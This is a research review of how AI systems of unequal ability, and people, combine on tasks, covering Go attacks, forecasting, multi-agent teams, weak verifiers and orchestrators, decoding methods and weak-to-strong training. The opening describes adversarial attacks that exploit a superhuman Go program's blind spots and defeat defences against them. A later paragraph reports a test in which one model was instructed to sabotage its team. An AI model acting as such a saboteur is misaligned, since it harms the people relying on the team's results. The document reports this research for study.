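Go players therefore cannot be ranked in a single order of strength, because an amateur can beat the attacking program, which beats KataGo, which beats any amateur. The attackers win by steering the game towards positions that KataGo badly misjudges. Human experts learned to do the same and could consistently beat several superhuman programs. Average scores against ordinary opponents had shown little sign of this weakness, even though Go programs train against opponents that are trying to beat them.

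The weakness persisted in versions of KataGo trained to resist the attack. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested further defences. Some stopped known attacks, but newly trained attackers got past every defence.

These attackers are useful for finding errors, but they would make poor teammates in an ordinary game because their moves would nearly always be worse than KataGo's own. A person who knows about the blind spot could help more by taking over when a dangerous position appears, but would rarely have anything to do unless the opponent was looking for such positions. Training the attackers also took a lot of computing power, up to 14% of what had gone into training KataGo itself.

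### When forecasts can be combined

Forecasting is a better field than chess for measuring a small human contribution, because it has no equivalent of the draw. Each forecast gets a score when the outcome is known, and researchers can combine human and AI forecasts afterwards without rerunning anything. A lower-ranked forecaster may have information that the leader's forecasts don't reflect, so a ranking of people and AI systems doesn't settle whether people still add something. The right comparison is between the best AI system's forecasts alone and those forecasts combined with human ones, using weights chosen before the outcomes are known.

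Suppose an AI system's probabilities are typically off by 10 percentage points and a human crowd's by 15. With the best weights, adding the crowd's forecasts reduces the AI's average squared error by 31% if their errors are independent, but by under 4% if the errors have a correlation of 0.5. Byun and Wilder found that people and language models tend to make similar errors on forecasting questions, which could greatly reduce what a crowd adds.

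Even a real gain may be hard to detect, because the outcome of any one question depends partly on chance. When true probabilities are close to 50%, detecting the gain from independent errors with reasonable confidence would take about 1,300 questions. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, it would take more than 11,000. A tournament with a few hundred questions could easily show no benefit from human forecasts even if a small one exists.

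Human forecasters may also consult AI systems before they answer, in which case the crowd's forecasts partly reflect the AI's. A test on such a crowd would underestimate what people could contribute if they worked independently.

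## Teams of language models of unequal strength

Unequal teams of language models are easier to study than teams of chess players or forecasters. Researchers can run a model on the same question many times, alone or with any partners, and give every team the same number of runs. The results still seem to conflict, mostly because researchers have combined the models' answers in different ways and compared the teams with different baselines.

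### Merging answers

In the best-known design, *Mixture-of-Agents*, several models, the proposers, answer a question separately. Any number of further layers of models can then read the previous layer's answers and write new ones. A final model, the aggregator, merges the last layer's answers into a single response.

*Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested the design with six openly available models on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 instructions. The score is roughly how often a judge based on GPT-4 prefers a response to a reference answer, adjusted for length. The best of the six, WizardLM, scored 51% alone, and four of the others scored between 31% and 44%. Together the six scored 65%, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-4o at 57.5%.

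In another version, GPT-4o was the final aggregator, merging the answers of six weaker models. This version scored 65.7%, eight points more than GPT-4o alone. Wang and colleagues conclude that a model tends to write better answers when it can read other models' answers, even if those are worse than its own.

This is synergy, but the team needed more than a dozen model runs per question, while GPT-4o alone needed one. The comparison also doesn't include GPT-4o merging several drafts of its own.

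In a test with equal numbers of drafts, a mixed team scored higher than a single model, but perhaps only because the single model was not the team's strongest member. Drafts from six different models led to a score of 61.3%, compared with 56.7% for six drafts from one model. Wang and colleagues also give 56.7% for drafts from Qwen1.5-110B, which was not the strongest member. When WizardLM supplied the drafts, the score was 63.8%, higher than the mixed team's.

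### More drafts from the best model

*Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares a mixed team of models with *Self-MoA*, which takes every draft from the best single model. On AlpacaEval, six drafts from WizardLM produced a combined answer that scored 65.7%, while one draft from each of the six models produced one that scored 59.1%. Both teams used the same aggregator and the same number of runs, so this is close to an equal-budget comparison. The mixed team still beat a single answer from WizardLM, which scored 53% in this study, so a study that compared only those two would have reported synergy.

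Li and colleagues also tested three small models with different specialities. The same general-purpose model merged six drafts each time. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Test | Best model alone | Other two alone | Best of 13 mixed teams | Six drafts from the best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 66.2 | 60.9 and 54.4 | 68.9 | 69.0 |
| Predicting what code does (CRUX) | 49.5 | 36.3 and 27.9 | 47.0 | 50.8 |
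| Mathematics (MATH) | 69.6 | 53.8 and 53.8 | 67.6 | 68.4 |

The best mixed team beat its strongest member only on general knowledge, where the second-best model was about five points behind. On the other two tests, where the second-best model was at least 13 points behind, no mixed team matched the best model alone. However, the aggregator was one of the weaker models on those two tests. In mathematics, when it combined six drafts from the best model, the result was slightly worse than a single answer from that model. A weak aggregator can therefore cause some of the loss that seems to come from weak proposers.

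Li and colleagues varied the mixture of models and the randomness of their answers to get about 70 teams for each test. The average quality of the drafts affected the result more than their diversity did. On the code test, an increase of one standard deviation in quality was associated with a gain of about 4.5 points, compared with 1.4 points for the same increase in diversity.

Adding a second model could lower accuracy even when it was only slightly weaker than the first. In one experiment, drafts from a second model were added after 30 drafts from the first had been merged. A second model of equal strength raised accuracy by about 2%, while one that was 5% weaker lowered it by more than 1.5%.

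Li and colleagues found that mixing models won only when they combined all three tests, so that each model was best at some of the questions. Two mixed teams then beat six drafts from the best all-round model, but by less than half a point. Using the right specialist for each test did better than both the mixed teams and the six drafts.

### Choosing an answer instead of merging

An aggregator has to rewrite even an excellent draft, but a selector can leave it unchanged. *When Agents Disagree* (Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev, 2026) compared the two methods on 42 tasks, including debugging code, writing fiction and analysing policy. Each team produced three answers, and then a panel of three other models chose one, the team members voted for one, or Claude Sonnet merged all three.

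The score is how often judges preferred the result to a single answer from Claude Opus, so 0.5 means no difference. At first the panel that chose the answers also judged them, which could inflate the scores. The last column gives the scores from two independent judges.

| Team | Method | Score | Independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Haiku | Panel chose | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 | Panel chose | 0.81 | 0.61 |
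| Opus three times | Panel chose | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 | Members voted | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 | Sonnet merged | 0.18 | 0.31 |

By the original scores, choosing beat merging on all 42 tasks. The independent judges ranked the teams in almost the same order but found much smaller gains.

The first row is the surprising one, because Claude Haiku is cheaper and weaker than GPT-5.4, the model it replaced. Maryanskyy and colleagues suggest that a weak answer makes the best one easier to recognise, but they call this result exploratory because they hadn't planned the comparison in advance. The swap also changed two things at once, giving the team a weaker member and two models from the same company.

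The study compared the teams only with Opus, which may not have been the best member. If the judges preferred Gemini's answers, a panel that usually chose Gemini would score well whoever the third member was. The result therefore doesn't establish synergy or show how large the gap between Haiku and the others was on these tasks.

The team of three Opus runs comes closest to an equal-budget comparison. It cost twice as much as the team with Haiku and did no better than one Opus run. The independent judges couldn't distinguish its answers from a single Opus answer. Choosing among repeated answers from a strong model may therefore gain much less than Li and colleagues gained by merging drafts from WizardLM.

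Maryanskyy and colleagues also give a formula for how good a selector has to be. Its quality is 0 if it chooses at random and 1 if it always finds the best answer. Adding different models helps only if the selector's quality is above

(strong − average) / (best − average).

Here *strong* is the strong model's average quality, *average* is the average quality of all the team's answers, and *best* is the average quality of the best answer to each question. In the earlier example with solo scores of 95 and 40, the threshold is (95 − 67.5) / (97 − 67.5), or 0.93. If the weaker member scores 90 instead of 40, the threshold falls to 0.36. The formula assumes that repeated runs of the strong model add nothing, which was true of Opus here but not of WizardLM.

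Wang and colleagues had found the opposite. In their study, Qwen1.5-110B produced clearly better results when it merged the drafts than when it picked one. They used the same model for both jobs, whereas Maryanskyy and colleagues compared a panel of three selectors with a single aggregator, which was also a smaller model than Opus. An aggregator that writes less well than the best proposer may make that proposer's answer worse. Neither study shows that one method is always better.

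### Discussion and compromise

*Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) tested teams whose models could reply to one another, unlike those in the experiments described above. Teams of four different models discussed each question for four rounds and then took a majority vote. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on five tests, with 100 questions from each.

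| Test | Best member alone | Other members alone | Team | Team told whom to trust | At least one member right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | 86.5 | 69 to 80 | 86 | 86 | 91.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 78 | 53.5 to 76 | 76 | 83 | 88.8 |
| SimpleQA | 52 | 32.5 to 35 | 51 | 60 | 62.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 29 | 12.5 to 15 | 28 | 36 | 47.5 |
| MATH-500 | 73.5 | 33.5 to 59.5 | 63 | 75 | 79 |

The teams scored between 0.5 and 10.5 points lower than the best single model. With 100 questions per test, only the loss on MATH-500 is hard to put down to chance. The paper's summary says the teams fell short of their best member by 6.3% to 41.1%, but those figures compare each team with an imaginary one that always follows whichever member is right, as in the last column. On Humanity's Last Exam, for example, the real team's score of 28 is 41.1% below the imaginary team's 47.5.

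The teams therefore did not achieve synergy, but in most cases they came close to their best member. Discussion helped them do so. On Humanity's Last Exam, the team scored 14% when it voted without discussion, because three much weaker models could outvote GPT-5. After discussion it scored 28%, so GPT-5 must often have persuaded the others. The teams also had an advantage in this comparison, since each used many more model runs than its best member did alone.

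For the column "told whom to trust", the researchers told each team which member had the most expertise on each question, based on who had answered it correctly. With this help the teams beat their best member on four of the five tests. The result shows that weaker members often had correct answers that the strongest one lacked, though a real team would have no answer key to consult. Even with this help, the teams did worse than they would have by copying the named member.

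To find out why, Pappu and colleagues used three exercises from research on human groups. In one, a crew has crash-landed on the moon and must rank 15 items by how much they would help it survive. The error is the total number of places by which the items differ from their positions in NASA's ranking. All the members were small models, and one of them received NASA's reasoning about the items, so the gap was in information rather than general ability.

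The informed member alone had an average error of about 15 places, and the team's error was 25. Telling the team who the expert was made no difference, even though the team was instructed to adopt the expert's whole ranking and change it only for a specific reason. When all four members had NASA's information, the error was 16, so discussion did little harm by itself. In the exercise about a student election, naming the expert reduced the team's error from 6.1 to 4.6, but the expert alone had an error of about 2.5.

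The transcripts suggest that the teams compromised too readily. In one, the expert argued that a heating unit should stay low on the list because the crew would be on the sunlit side of the moon in heated and cooled spacesuits. Another member acknowledged the argument but proposed moving the unit up to eighth place as a compromise. On two of the three exercises, teams did significantly worse when non-experts proposed more compromises and better when they deferred to the expert more often. These are correlations, so they don't prove that compromise caused the errors.

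Instructions could reduce the problem but not remove it. On the moon exercise, an automatic search for better instructions produced one that told the team to copy the expert exactly. This reduced the team's error from 23.2 to 16.8, still above the expert's own 13.6. Pappu and colleagues contrast this with earlier studies in which human groups matched an expert once they knew who it was. People don't always manage this either, as the pairs with one noisy display showed.

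The loss also grew with team size. Pappu and colleagues compared teams of two, four and eight, and larger teams fell further behind the expert on all three exercises, whether or not they were told which member was the expert. Each additional non-expert adds an opinion to accommodate and a vote.

The same habit may protect a team against a hostile member. In another test, one model received the worst possible ranking and orders to sabotage the group, but the team's results hardly got worse. No other member had expert information, so the test doesn't show whether a team can resist a saboteur and still benefit from an expert.

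### Sharing notes without having to agree

A strong solver can use weaker partners' work without reaching agreement with them. In *AgentFugue*, Hu, Qian and colleagues (2026) had several models work separately on the same question, usually one that needed a long web search. A shared hub, run by a small model trained for the job, kept notes on what each had found, tried or ruled out. Any model could ask the hub for details of another's work and then continue its own search.

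In one experiment, researchers built up a team of four models that scored about 36%, 44%, 56% and 61% alone on the web-search test BrowseComp. In the full team, the weaker models each gained more than ten points over their solo scores, and the strongest, Kimi-K2.5, gained a few. Kimi's solo score was about 25 points above the weakest member's, so this is some evidence that much weaker partners can help a strong solver, or at least that they needn't hold it back.

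The evidence for Kimi's own gain is weak. The researchers used at most 200 questions, so chance alone could produce a difference of a few points. Some of the gain may also come from the hub's summaries of Kimi's own work, which could help even a model working alone. The researchers also didn't compare the mixed team with four copies of Kimi sharing a hub. In another part of the study, two copies of the 56% model with a hub scored 71%, so more copies of Kimi might well have helped more than the weaker models did.

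Hu and colleagues took the team's answer from whichever model reported the highest confidence. This rule often missed a correct answer that one of the models had found. The gains to individual models didn't depend on the rule, because each model had selected what to use on its own.

This arrangement is closer to search than to judgement. The weak model proposes where to find a document, and the strong model can open the document and check whether it answers the question. That is much easier than checking a weak model's opinion about the final answer.

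### Do better models make the same mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often 71 models made the same mistakes on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a second set of answers, from 349 models, the rates were 42% and 13%.

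Kim and colleagues found that models made more similar errors when they came from the same company or were similar in design or size. Even after accounting for these factors, more accurate models had more similar errors. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend with a different measure.

Shared errors are a serious problem for voting. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a test of 15 models in which models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. Adding more models may eventually stop helping, as with averages of correlated estimates. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves this for teams in which every pair of models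 has the same error correlation.

Every model fails on some of the same questions, and no method of choosing among their answers can fix those errors. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that 15 leading models all failed on about 3% of the questions in each of two tests. A standard statistical model based on the average correlation between pairs predicted only 0.1% on one test and 0.5% on the other. Estimates based on pairwise correlations can therefore overstate the share of questions that at least one model in a team answers correctly.

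It is less certain that improvement makes models' errors more alike, because Kim and colleagues compared strong models with weak ones rather than following models over time. A very accurate model fails mainly on questions where one wrong answer is especially tempting or the answer key is wrong, and other accurate models are likely to fail there in the same way. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), by contrast, the errors of the two best models were almost uncorrelated across 62 tasks (0.12), while those of the weaker models had an average correlation of 0.90.

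If strong models tend to fail together, a weaker model might be useful because it fails differently. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) examines models that judge which of two responses is better. The average error correlation was 0.42 between leading models from different companies, but 0.07 between a leading model and an open one. The paper concludes that mixing models of different ability adds independent evidence.

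That conclusion may be too optimistic, because a low correlation can be misleading when one solver is much stronger, as the example with scores of 95 and 40 showed. The weaker judge's usefulness to a team depends on how often it is right when the stronger one is wrong, and we can't work that out from a correlation of 0.07.

Repeated runs of the same model may also become less useful as models improve. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) cites an earlier study that took the median of 30 attempts by the same model at a rough numerical estimate. Taking the median helped weak models a great deal but didn't help the strongest at all. Together with the three identical-looking Opus answers, this suggests that a weaker partner may sometimes need to add only a little to be more useful than another run of the strong model.

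### Choosing partners by their errors

Researchers can measure which models complement one another before forming a team. In *Which Models Work Well Together?*, Teng, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran 11 small open models on practice questions and recorded how accurate each was, how often each pair failed together, and how differently the models spread their probabilities over the possible answers. They then formed teams of three that scored well on a weighted sum of these measures.

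On seven multiple-choice tests, the teams averaged 75.5% accuracy, compared with 74.7% for teams chosen by accuracy alone and 71.9% for a majority vote over three runs of the best single model. All three methods used three runs per question, so mixing models worked better than rerunning the best one with roughly equal resources, not counting the practice questions. The teams' combination rule was trained on those questions, but simply averaging the members' probabilities worked almost as well.

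Considering the models' errors as well as their accuracy brought only a small gain, all of it from three of the seven tests. On the other four, selecting by accuracy alone gave the same team. On six further tests, the gain was 0.3 points. Teng and colleagues found that the strongest models tended to be the most alike, so the method sometimes replaced one of them with a slightly weaker model that made different mistakes.

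All 11 models were of similar size, so the study doesn't test large gaps in ability. The method's weights suggest that it would select a much weaker model only if that model's errors were very different from the others'. Accuracy counted nearly eight times as much as differences in errors and 20 times as much as differences in probabilities, with all three measured on comparable scales.

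## Small models that check, direct, advise or serve as a contrast

When a weak model answers the same questions as a strong one, something has to choose between their answers or merge them. A weak model can also do a different job, which may need only one ability, such as recognising a good answer or choosing which model should answer. It may be good at that even if it is much worse than the strong model at solving the problem.

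### Checking a strong model's answers

Few people could quickly find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,633, but anyone with a pencil can confirm that 89 × 97 works. Checking saves less work on questions of fact, because a checker that doesn't know the answer has little basis for judging the one it is given.

In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.3 70B answer each question 100 times and 33 other models judge the answers. Llama 3.3 70B has 70 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and the judges had 7 to 72 billion. The table shows how often each method chose a correct answer, averaged over four tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge.

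| Way of choosing | Correct |
|---|---|
| Take the first answer | 68.4% |
| Take the most common answer | 72.2% |
| Use the checker with the best public ranking | 72.7% |
| Average the scores of ten leading checkers | 69.1% |
| Combine the checkers with Weaver, the researchers' method | 87.7% |
| Use a perfect checker | 91.9% |

Weaver achieved about four-fifths of the gain a perfect checker would have brought. A plain average achieved almost none, because it gave bad checkers as much weight as good ones.

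Weaver gives more weight to accurate checkers, as the best rule for weighted votes does, but it has to estimate their accuracy almost without an answer key. It does this from how often they agree. Suppose three checkers make their mistakes independently and are equally accurate on right and wrong answers. If checkers 1 and 2 are accurate with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, the share of answers on which they agree, *a*, satisfies

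2*a* − 1 = (2*p*₁ − 1)(2*p*₂ − 1).

Each pair gives one such equation. If the three pairs agree on 74%, 58% and 56% of answers, the checkers must be 90%, 80% and 60% accurate, assuming they all do better than chance. Weaver solves a more general version of this problem and uses the true answers to only 1% of the questions. Real checkers share some errors, so Weaver's estimates are approximate, and each extra checker adds less than the one before.

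Many of these checkers were about as large as the model they checked, so the main result is only partly about weak checkers. The better evidence is a smaller checker that Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained to imitate Weaver's scores. It has 400 million parameters, less than 1% as many as Llama 70B, but kept about 98% of Weaver's accuracy on graduate-level science questions it hadn't seen. Running it adds less than 1% to the compute needed to generate the answers. But it learned from much larger checkers and from other questions in the same test, so it may not be able to check other kinds of work.

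Running the full set of checkers takes a lot of computation. Using the same computation for more votes would have helped little, since majority voting soon stopped improving. But a single answer from o3-mini, a more capable OpenAI model, scored 86.7%, so switching models would have been much simpler.

A checker can recognise right answers that the strong model produces but can't pick out itself. It can't help when none of the answers are right, and Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that Weaver struggled on very hard competition problems, where few of them were. They did not test the same small checkers on increasingly strong models, so the study doesn't show how quickly the benefit shrinks as the gap in ability grows.

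### Directing stronger models

In *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor* (2025), Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues trained a 7B model to direct larger ones. For each problem, the Conductor writes a plan of up to five steps. Each step names a model, gives it an instruction and specifies whether it receives the results of earlier steps. The researchers trained the Conductor on 960 problems, rewarding plans that led to the right final answer.

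The Conductor could call on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and four weaker open models. Its teams averaged 77.3% across seven tests, compared with 74.8% for GPT-5, the best single model. The next table, which covers three tests the Conductor wasn't trained on, suggests where the gain came from. The third and fourth rows are averages of the published scores.

| Who did the work | Average score |
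|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 68.6 |
| The Conductor directing only GPT-5 | 69.8 |
| The best single model for each test | 71.0 |
| Untrained Gemini directing the three strongest models | 72.0 |
| The Conductor directing all the models | 72.9 |

More than half of the Conductor's lead over GPT-5 could have come from using the best model for each test. The gain was only about a point when the Conductor had GPT-5 alone to direct, even though it could call GPT-5 several times per problem. Gemini directed almost as well as the Conductor, without any training for the job.

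Training mattered much more on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. The Conductor, which had trained on an older version of the test, scored 83.9, while Gemini as director scored 70.3. Nielsen and colleagues found that the untrained directors didn't account for how weak Claude was on this test. The Conductor had learned to have Gemini and Claude plan the solution and GPT-5 write the final code.

Extra attempts don't explain the whole gain. On four tests with the same kinds of problems the Conductor had trained on, and with strict limits on the length of each answer, GPT-5 averaged 64.5% after revising its work up to five times. The Conductor's teams averaged 72.4% with about three calls per problem.

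The weak model that helped most was the Conductor, which directed the other models. The four open models contributed little. The Conductor rarely used them, although it sometimes succeeded by having one do the final check when GPT-5 kept ignoring a test's formatting rules. When GPT-5 directed all seven models, it gave the weak ones important jobs and averaged 60.0 on four tests, compared with 72.2 when it worked alone.

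A smaller director may help less. A 3B version of the Conductor learned to choose the same models as the 7B version, but it wrote worse instructions and scored lower on LiveCodeBench.

Another small director slightly improved accuracy and greatly reduced cost. In *ToolOrchestra*, Su, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained an 8B model, Orchestrator, to choose among web search, a program that runs code, and other models, including GPT-5. The training rewarded low cost and speed as well as correct answers. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, Orchestrator scored 37.1%, compared with 35.1% for GPT-5 with search and code. Across this and another test, it cost 9.2 cents per question, while GPT-5 cost 30.2 cents.

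Orchestrator's 8B base model scored only 4.7% with search and code alone, so the gap in ability was very large. Orchestrator contributed by choosing when to call an expensive model. General ability doesn't guarantee that a model does this well. When GPT-5 directed the same tools and models, it passed most of the work to the weaker GPT-5 mini and scored 21.2%.

In *Weak-for-Strong* (Nie, Feng and colleagues, 2025), a 7B model directs a stronger model through a slower process. It writes a program that calls the stronger model, tests the program on practice questions, and revises it, for ten rounds. For mathematics problems in several languages, its program has the stronger model translate each problem into English and write several pieces of code to solve it, then takes the most common result.

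With GPT-4o mini as the stronger model, these programs scored 45.9% on graduate-level science questions, compared with 37.4% for GPT-4o mini when it saw five worked examples and 39.4% when it voted over five of its own answers. The trained 7B model also designed better programs than GPT-4o. But none of the stronger models in this study was among the best of its time, and Nie and colleagues expect that a wider gap between the weaker and stronger models could bring new problems.

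### Advising a stronger model

An adviser comments on each problem rather than dividing up the work, and the strong model reads the comment before giving its final answer. Asawa, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Advisor*, trained small open models to give such advice, rewarding them when it led to better final answers.

One task was to calculate people's taxes from long official instructions. The strong model made a first attempt, the adviser commented on it, and the strong model revised its answer. Another task was to translate into English from Kalamang, a language with very little written material. The translation score measures how closely the result matches a correct translation.

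The table compares advisers and directors before and after training.

| Task and stronger model | Stronger model alone | With untrained small model | With trained small model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5 (Su and colleagues) | 35.1 | 30.6 | 37.1 |
| Science questions, GPT-4o mini (Nie and colleagues) | 37.4 | 39.8 | 45.9 |
| Taxes, GPT-4.1 mini (Asawa and colleagues) | 64.8 | 52.0 | 76.8 |
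| Kalamang, GPT-4o mini (Asawa and colleagues) | 33.1 | 33.2 | 45.8 |

In these four cases, most or all of the gain came from training on feedback. Tax advice from an untrained advisor made the stronger model considerably worse, so the chance to revise its answer doesn't explain the improvement after training.

Training the stronger model directly might have improved it more than training its adviser. Asawa and colleagues tested this on translation, with a 3B model advising a 7B one. Training the adviser raised the score from 31.2 to 39.0, while training the 7B model raised it to 42.4. Small advisers are therefore most useful when users can't retrain the strong model, such as when a company offers it only as an online service.

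The researchers also paired advisers trained with a weaker model with a stronger one, a rare direct test of what happens as the gap grows. In translation, the gain fell from 12.7 points with GPT-4o mini to 1.6 with GPT-5, which translated nearly as well without advice. On taxes, the gain rose from 12 points with GPT-4.1 mini to 18.4 with GPT-5.2, though this test had only 25 cases. On a general mathematics test, an adviser brought no significant gain even to GPT-4o mini.

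The benefit therefore depends less on the size of the gap in ability than on whether the adviser has learned something the strong model still lacks. This can be a fact about the user rather than a skill. In another experiment, advisers learned from feedback how long each user liked reviews to be, which GPT-5 couldn't have worked out from the request.

### Proposing many cheap ideas

A weak model can also propose solutions for a reliable checker to test. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that keeps a collection of programs, each representing a possible solution to a problem. A language model alters some of the better programs, and an evaluator, usually supplied by the user, scores the new versions.

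*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) used two models to generate proposals. Gemini 2.0 Flash is small and fast, so it can produce many ideas, while Gemini 2.0 Pro is slower but sometimes produces better ones. In an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a system, using only a small model gave worse results, which shows that the strong model was useful. The ablations did not test the strong model alone on the same budget, so they don't show whether the weak model was useful too.

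Whether to include the weak model depends on its price. Suppose 1 in 100 of the strong model's proposals improves the best solution so far, compared with 1 in 500 of the weak model's, but a weak proposal costs a tenth as much. Ten weak proposals then cost the same as one strong proposal and have about a 2% chance of yielding an improvement, instead of 1%. If the weak model's success rate falls below 1 in 1,000, the strong model yields more improvements for the same money. As the gap in success rates widens, the weak model therefore stops being worth including unless its relative price falls just as fast or it finds improvements that the strong model never would.

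*CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system of the same kind, shows that the answer depends on the problem. On two problems of packing circles into a square, a 30B open model found solutions as good as those of a mixture of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, and slightly better than AlphaEvolve's published ones. On two hexagon-packing problems, the Gemini mixture beat the 30B model, and AlphaEvolve beat both. These comparisons use the best solutions found, so luck may account for some of the differences.

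### Subtracting a weak model's errors

A weak model can even help by showing a strong one what to avoid. *Contrastive Decoding* (2022) does this with text. Language models write one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word, and they give each possible next token a probability. The method picks the token with the highest value of

log *p*(strong) − log *p*(weak),

where the two terms are the probabilities from the strong and weak models. It considers only tokens that the strong model finds reasonably likely compared with its favourite.

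Suppose the text so far is "The cat sat on the mat. The dog sat on the", and the models give these probabilities:

| Next word | Strong model | Weak model | Strong divided by weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| mat | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| sofa | 0.3 | 0.03 | 10 |
| senate | 0.001 | 0.00001 | 100 |

The strong model alone would most often repeat "mat". The weak model tends to repeat itself even more, so the subtraction favours "sofa". "Senate" has the highest ratio, but the method excludes it because the strong model gives it such a low probability. *An Empirical Study On Contrastive Search And Contrastive Decoding* (2022) gives GPT2-XL and GPT2-Small, two versions of the same model, as a typical pair.

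Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2024), in *Guiding a Diffusion Model with a Bad Version of Itself*, applied a similar idea to images. Their models start with random noise and remove it step by step. At each step, the method takes the strong model's prediction and moves it further away from the weak model's:

strong + (*w* − 1)(strong − weak).

When *w* is above 1, the weak model has a negative weight, as in the best combination of two forecasts with highly correlated errors. If the strong model's prediction is 1 too high and the weak model's is 3 too high, setting *w* to 1.5 removes the error.

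The weak model was a smaller version of the strong one with a sixteenth of the training. Using it to guide the strong model reduced the strong model's Fréchet inception distance, a measure of how much generated images differ from real ones as a group, from 2.56 to 1.34. The largest model in the same series scored 1.91 without guidance, so the two small models together did better than a much larger one. Training the weak model added 3.6% to the training compute, but both models have to run at each step of generating an image.

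To test why this works, Karras and colleagues deliberately damaged copies of one model. Guidance restored the original quality almost exactly when both copies had the same kind of damage and one had more of it, but it didn't help at all when they had different kinds. In averaging, by contrast, a partner is most useful if it makes different mistakes.

Serving as a contrast is also the only job here that requires a weak model to be clearly worse. The errors it shares with the strong model must be large enough to stand out from the random differences between any two models. A guide with a sixteenth of the training gave the best results. Halving that amount made little difference, but doubling it made the guide less useful. Reducing the guide by two sizes instead of one made the results very sensitive to the choice of *w*.

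The gain also depends on how good the strong model is. For the largest model in the series, guidance improved the score by 0.66, about half as much as for the smaller one. The method in *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024) creates a bad version by training a model on its own output, so the bad version doesn't have to be smaller.

### Drafting text to save time

In *speculative decoding*, a small model makes a strong one faster without changing the quality of its text. A language model normally runs once for every token it generates, but it can check several proposed tokens in a single run. This takes little extra time because moving data in memory is often slower than the calculations. *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (2022) has a small model draft the next few tokens and the large one check them together.

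The method accepts each drafted token with a probability of

min(1, *p*(large) / *p*(small)).

After the first rejection, the method discards the rest of the draft and picks a replacement from the tokens to which the small model gave a lower probability than the large model did. Suppose the large model would write "yes" 70% of the time and "no" 30% of the time, but the small model writes each half the time. The method keeps every "yes" and 60% of the "no"s, and changes the other "no"s to "yes". The result is 50% + 20% = 70% "yes" and 30% "no", the same as the large model's proportions.

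*Self-Orchestrating Language Models* (2026) notes that the output follows the large model's probabilities however bad the small model is, so the small model can neither worsen nor improve the answers. It contributes only by drafting the easy words.

The time saved shrinks as the gap between the models grows. The table is for a small model that drafts five tokens at a time, each taking 5% as long as a run of the large model, under the assumption that every drafted token is equally likely to be accepted.

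| Chance of accepting each drafted token | Tokens per run of the large model | Overall speed |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.7 | 3.0 times as fast |
| 40% | 1.7 | 1.3 times as fast |
| 10% | 1.1 | 0.9 times as fast |

*Cascade Speculative Drafting for Even Faster LLM Inference* (2023) describes speed-ups of two to three times. *A Survey on Efficient Inference for Large Language Models* (2024) lists smaller speed-ups for one open-source version, between 1.05 and about 2 times. It also notes that acceptance depends heavily on how closely the two models' probabilities match.

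### Teaching a stronger model

A weak model can also label examples for a stronger one to learn from. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-4 on answers from a far weaker model, at about the level of GPT-2. When the training method let GPT-4 disagree with the weaker model's answers where it was confident, GPT-4 came close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks.

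The student could surpass its teacher because it already had most of the knowledge it needed and mainly learned from the labels which task to do. This is augmentation rather than synergy, since GPT-4 does even better when it learns from correct labels. A weak teacher is useful only if correct labels are scarce and the strong model can't work out the task from instructions.

*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that the weak teacher and the training objective are the main limits on the student. A wider gap in ability between teacher and student therefore hurts if it means a worse teacher. Under certain assumptions, the student's advantage over the teacher is at least as large as the disagreement between them. A student that trains too long on the weak labels starts to copy the teacher's mistakes and loses this advantage.

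## What people contributed to AI results in mathematics and computer science

In 2026, AI systems proved theorems that the mathematicians working with them had tried and failed to prove. The people involved did much the same jobs as small models that direct, advise or check a stronger model. Published accounts describe who chose the problem, supplied ideas, steered the work, checked it and decided what to publish. Many of these accounts come from the companies that built the systems, which have an interest in stressing how much the AI did alone.

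### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

The most detailed account concerns Fermat's Last Theorem, whose first proof Andrew Wiles published in 1995. To *formalize* the proof is to translate it into code that the proof assistant Lean can check, which requires spelling out every step, however obvious. In 2024, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London started a community effort to do this. In August 2026, dozens of agents running Anthropic's Claude finished the formalization in 11 days. Anthropic reports that they wrote 13 million lines of code and proved about 29,500 intermediate theorems.

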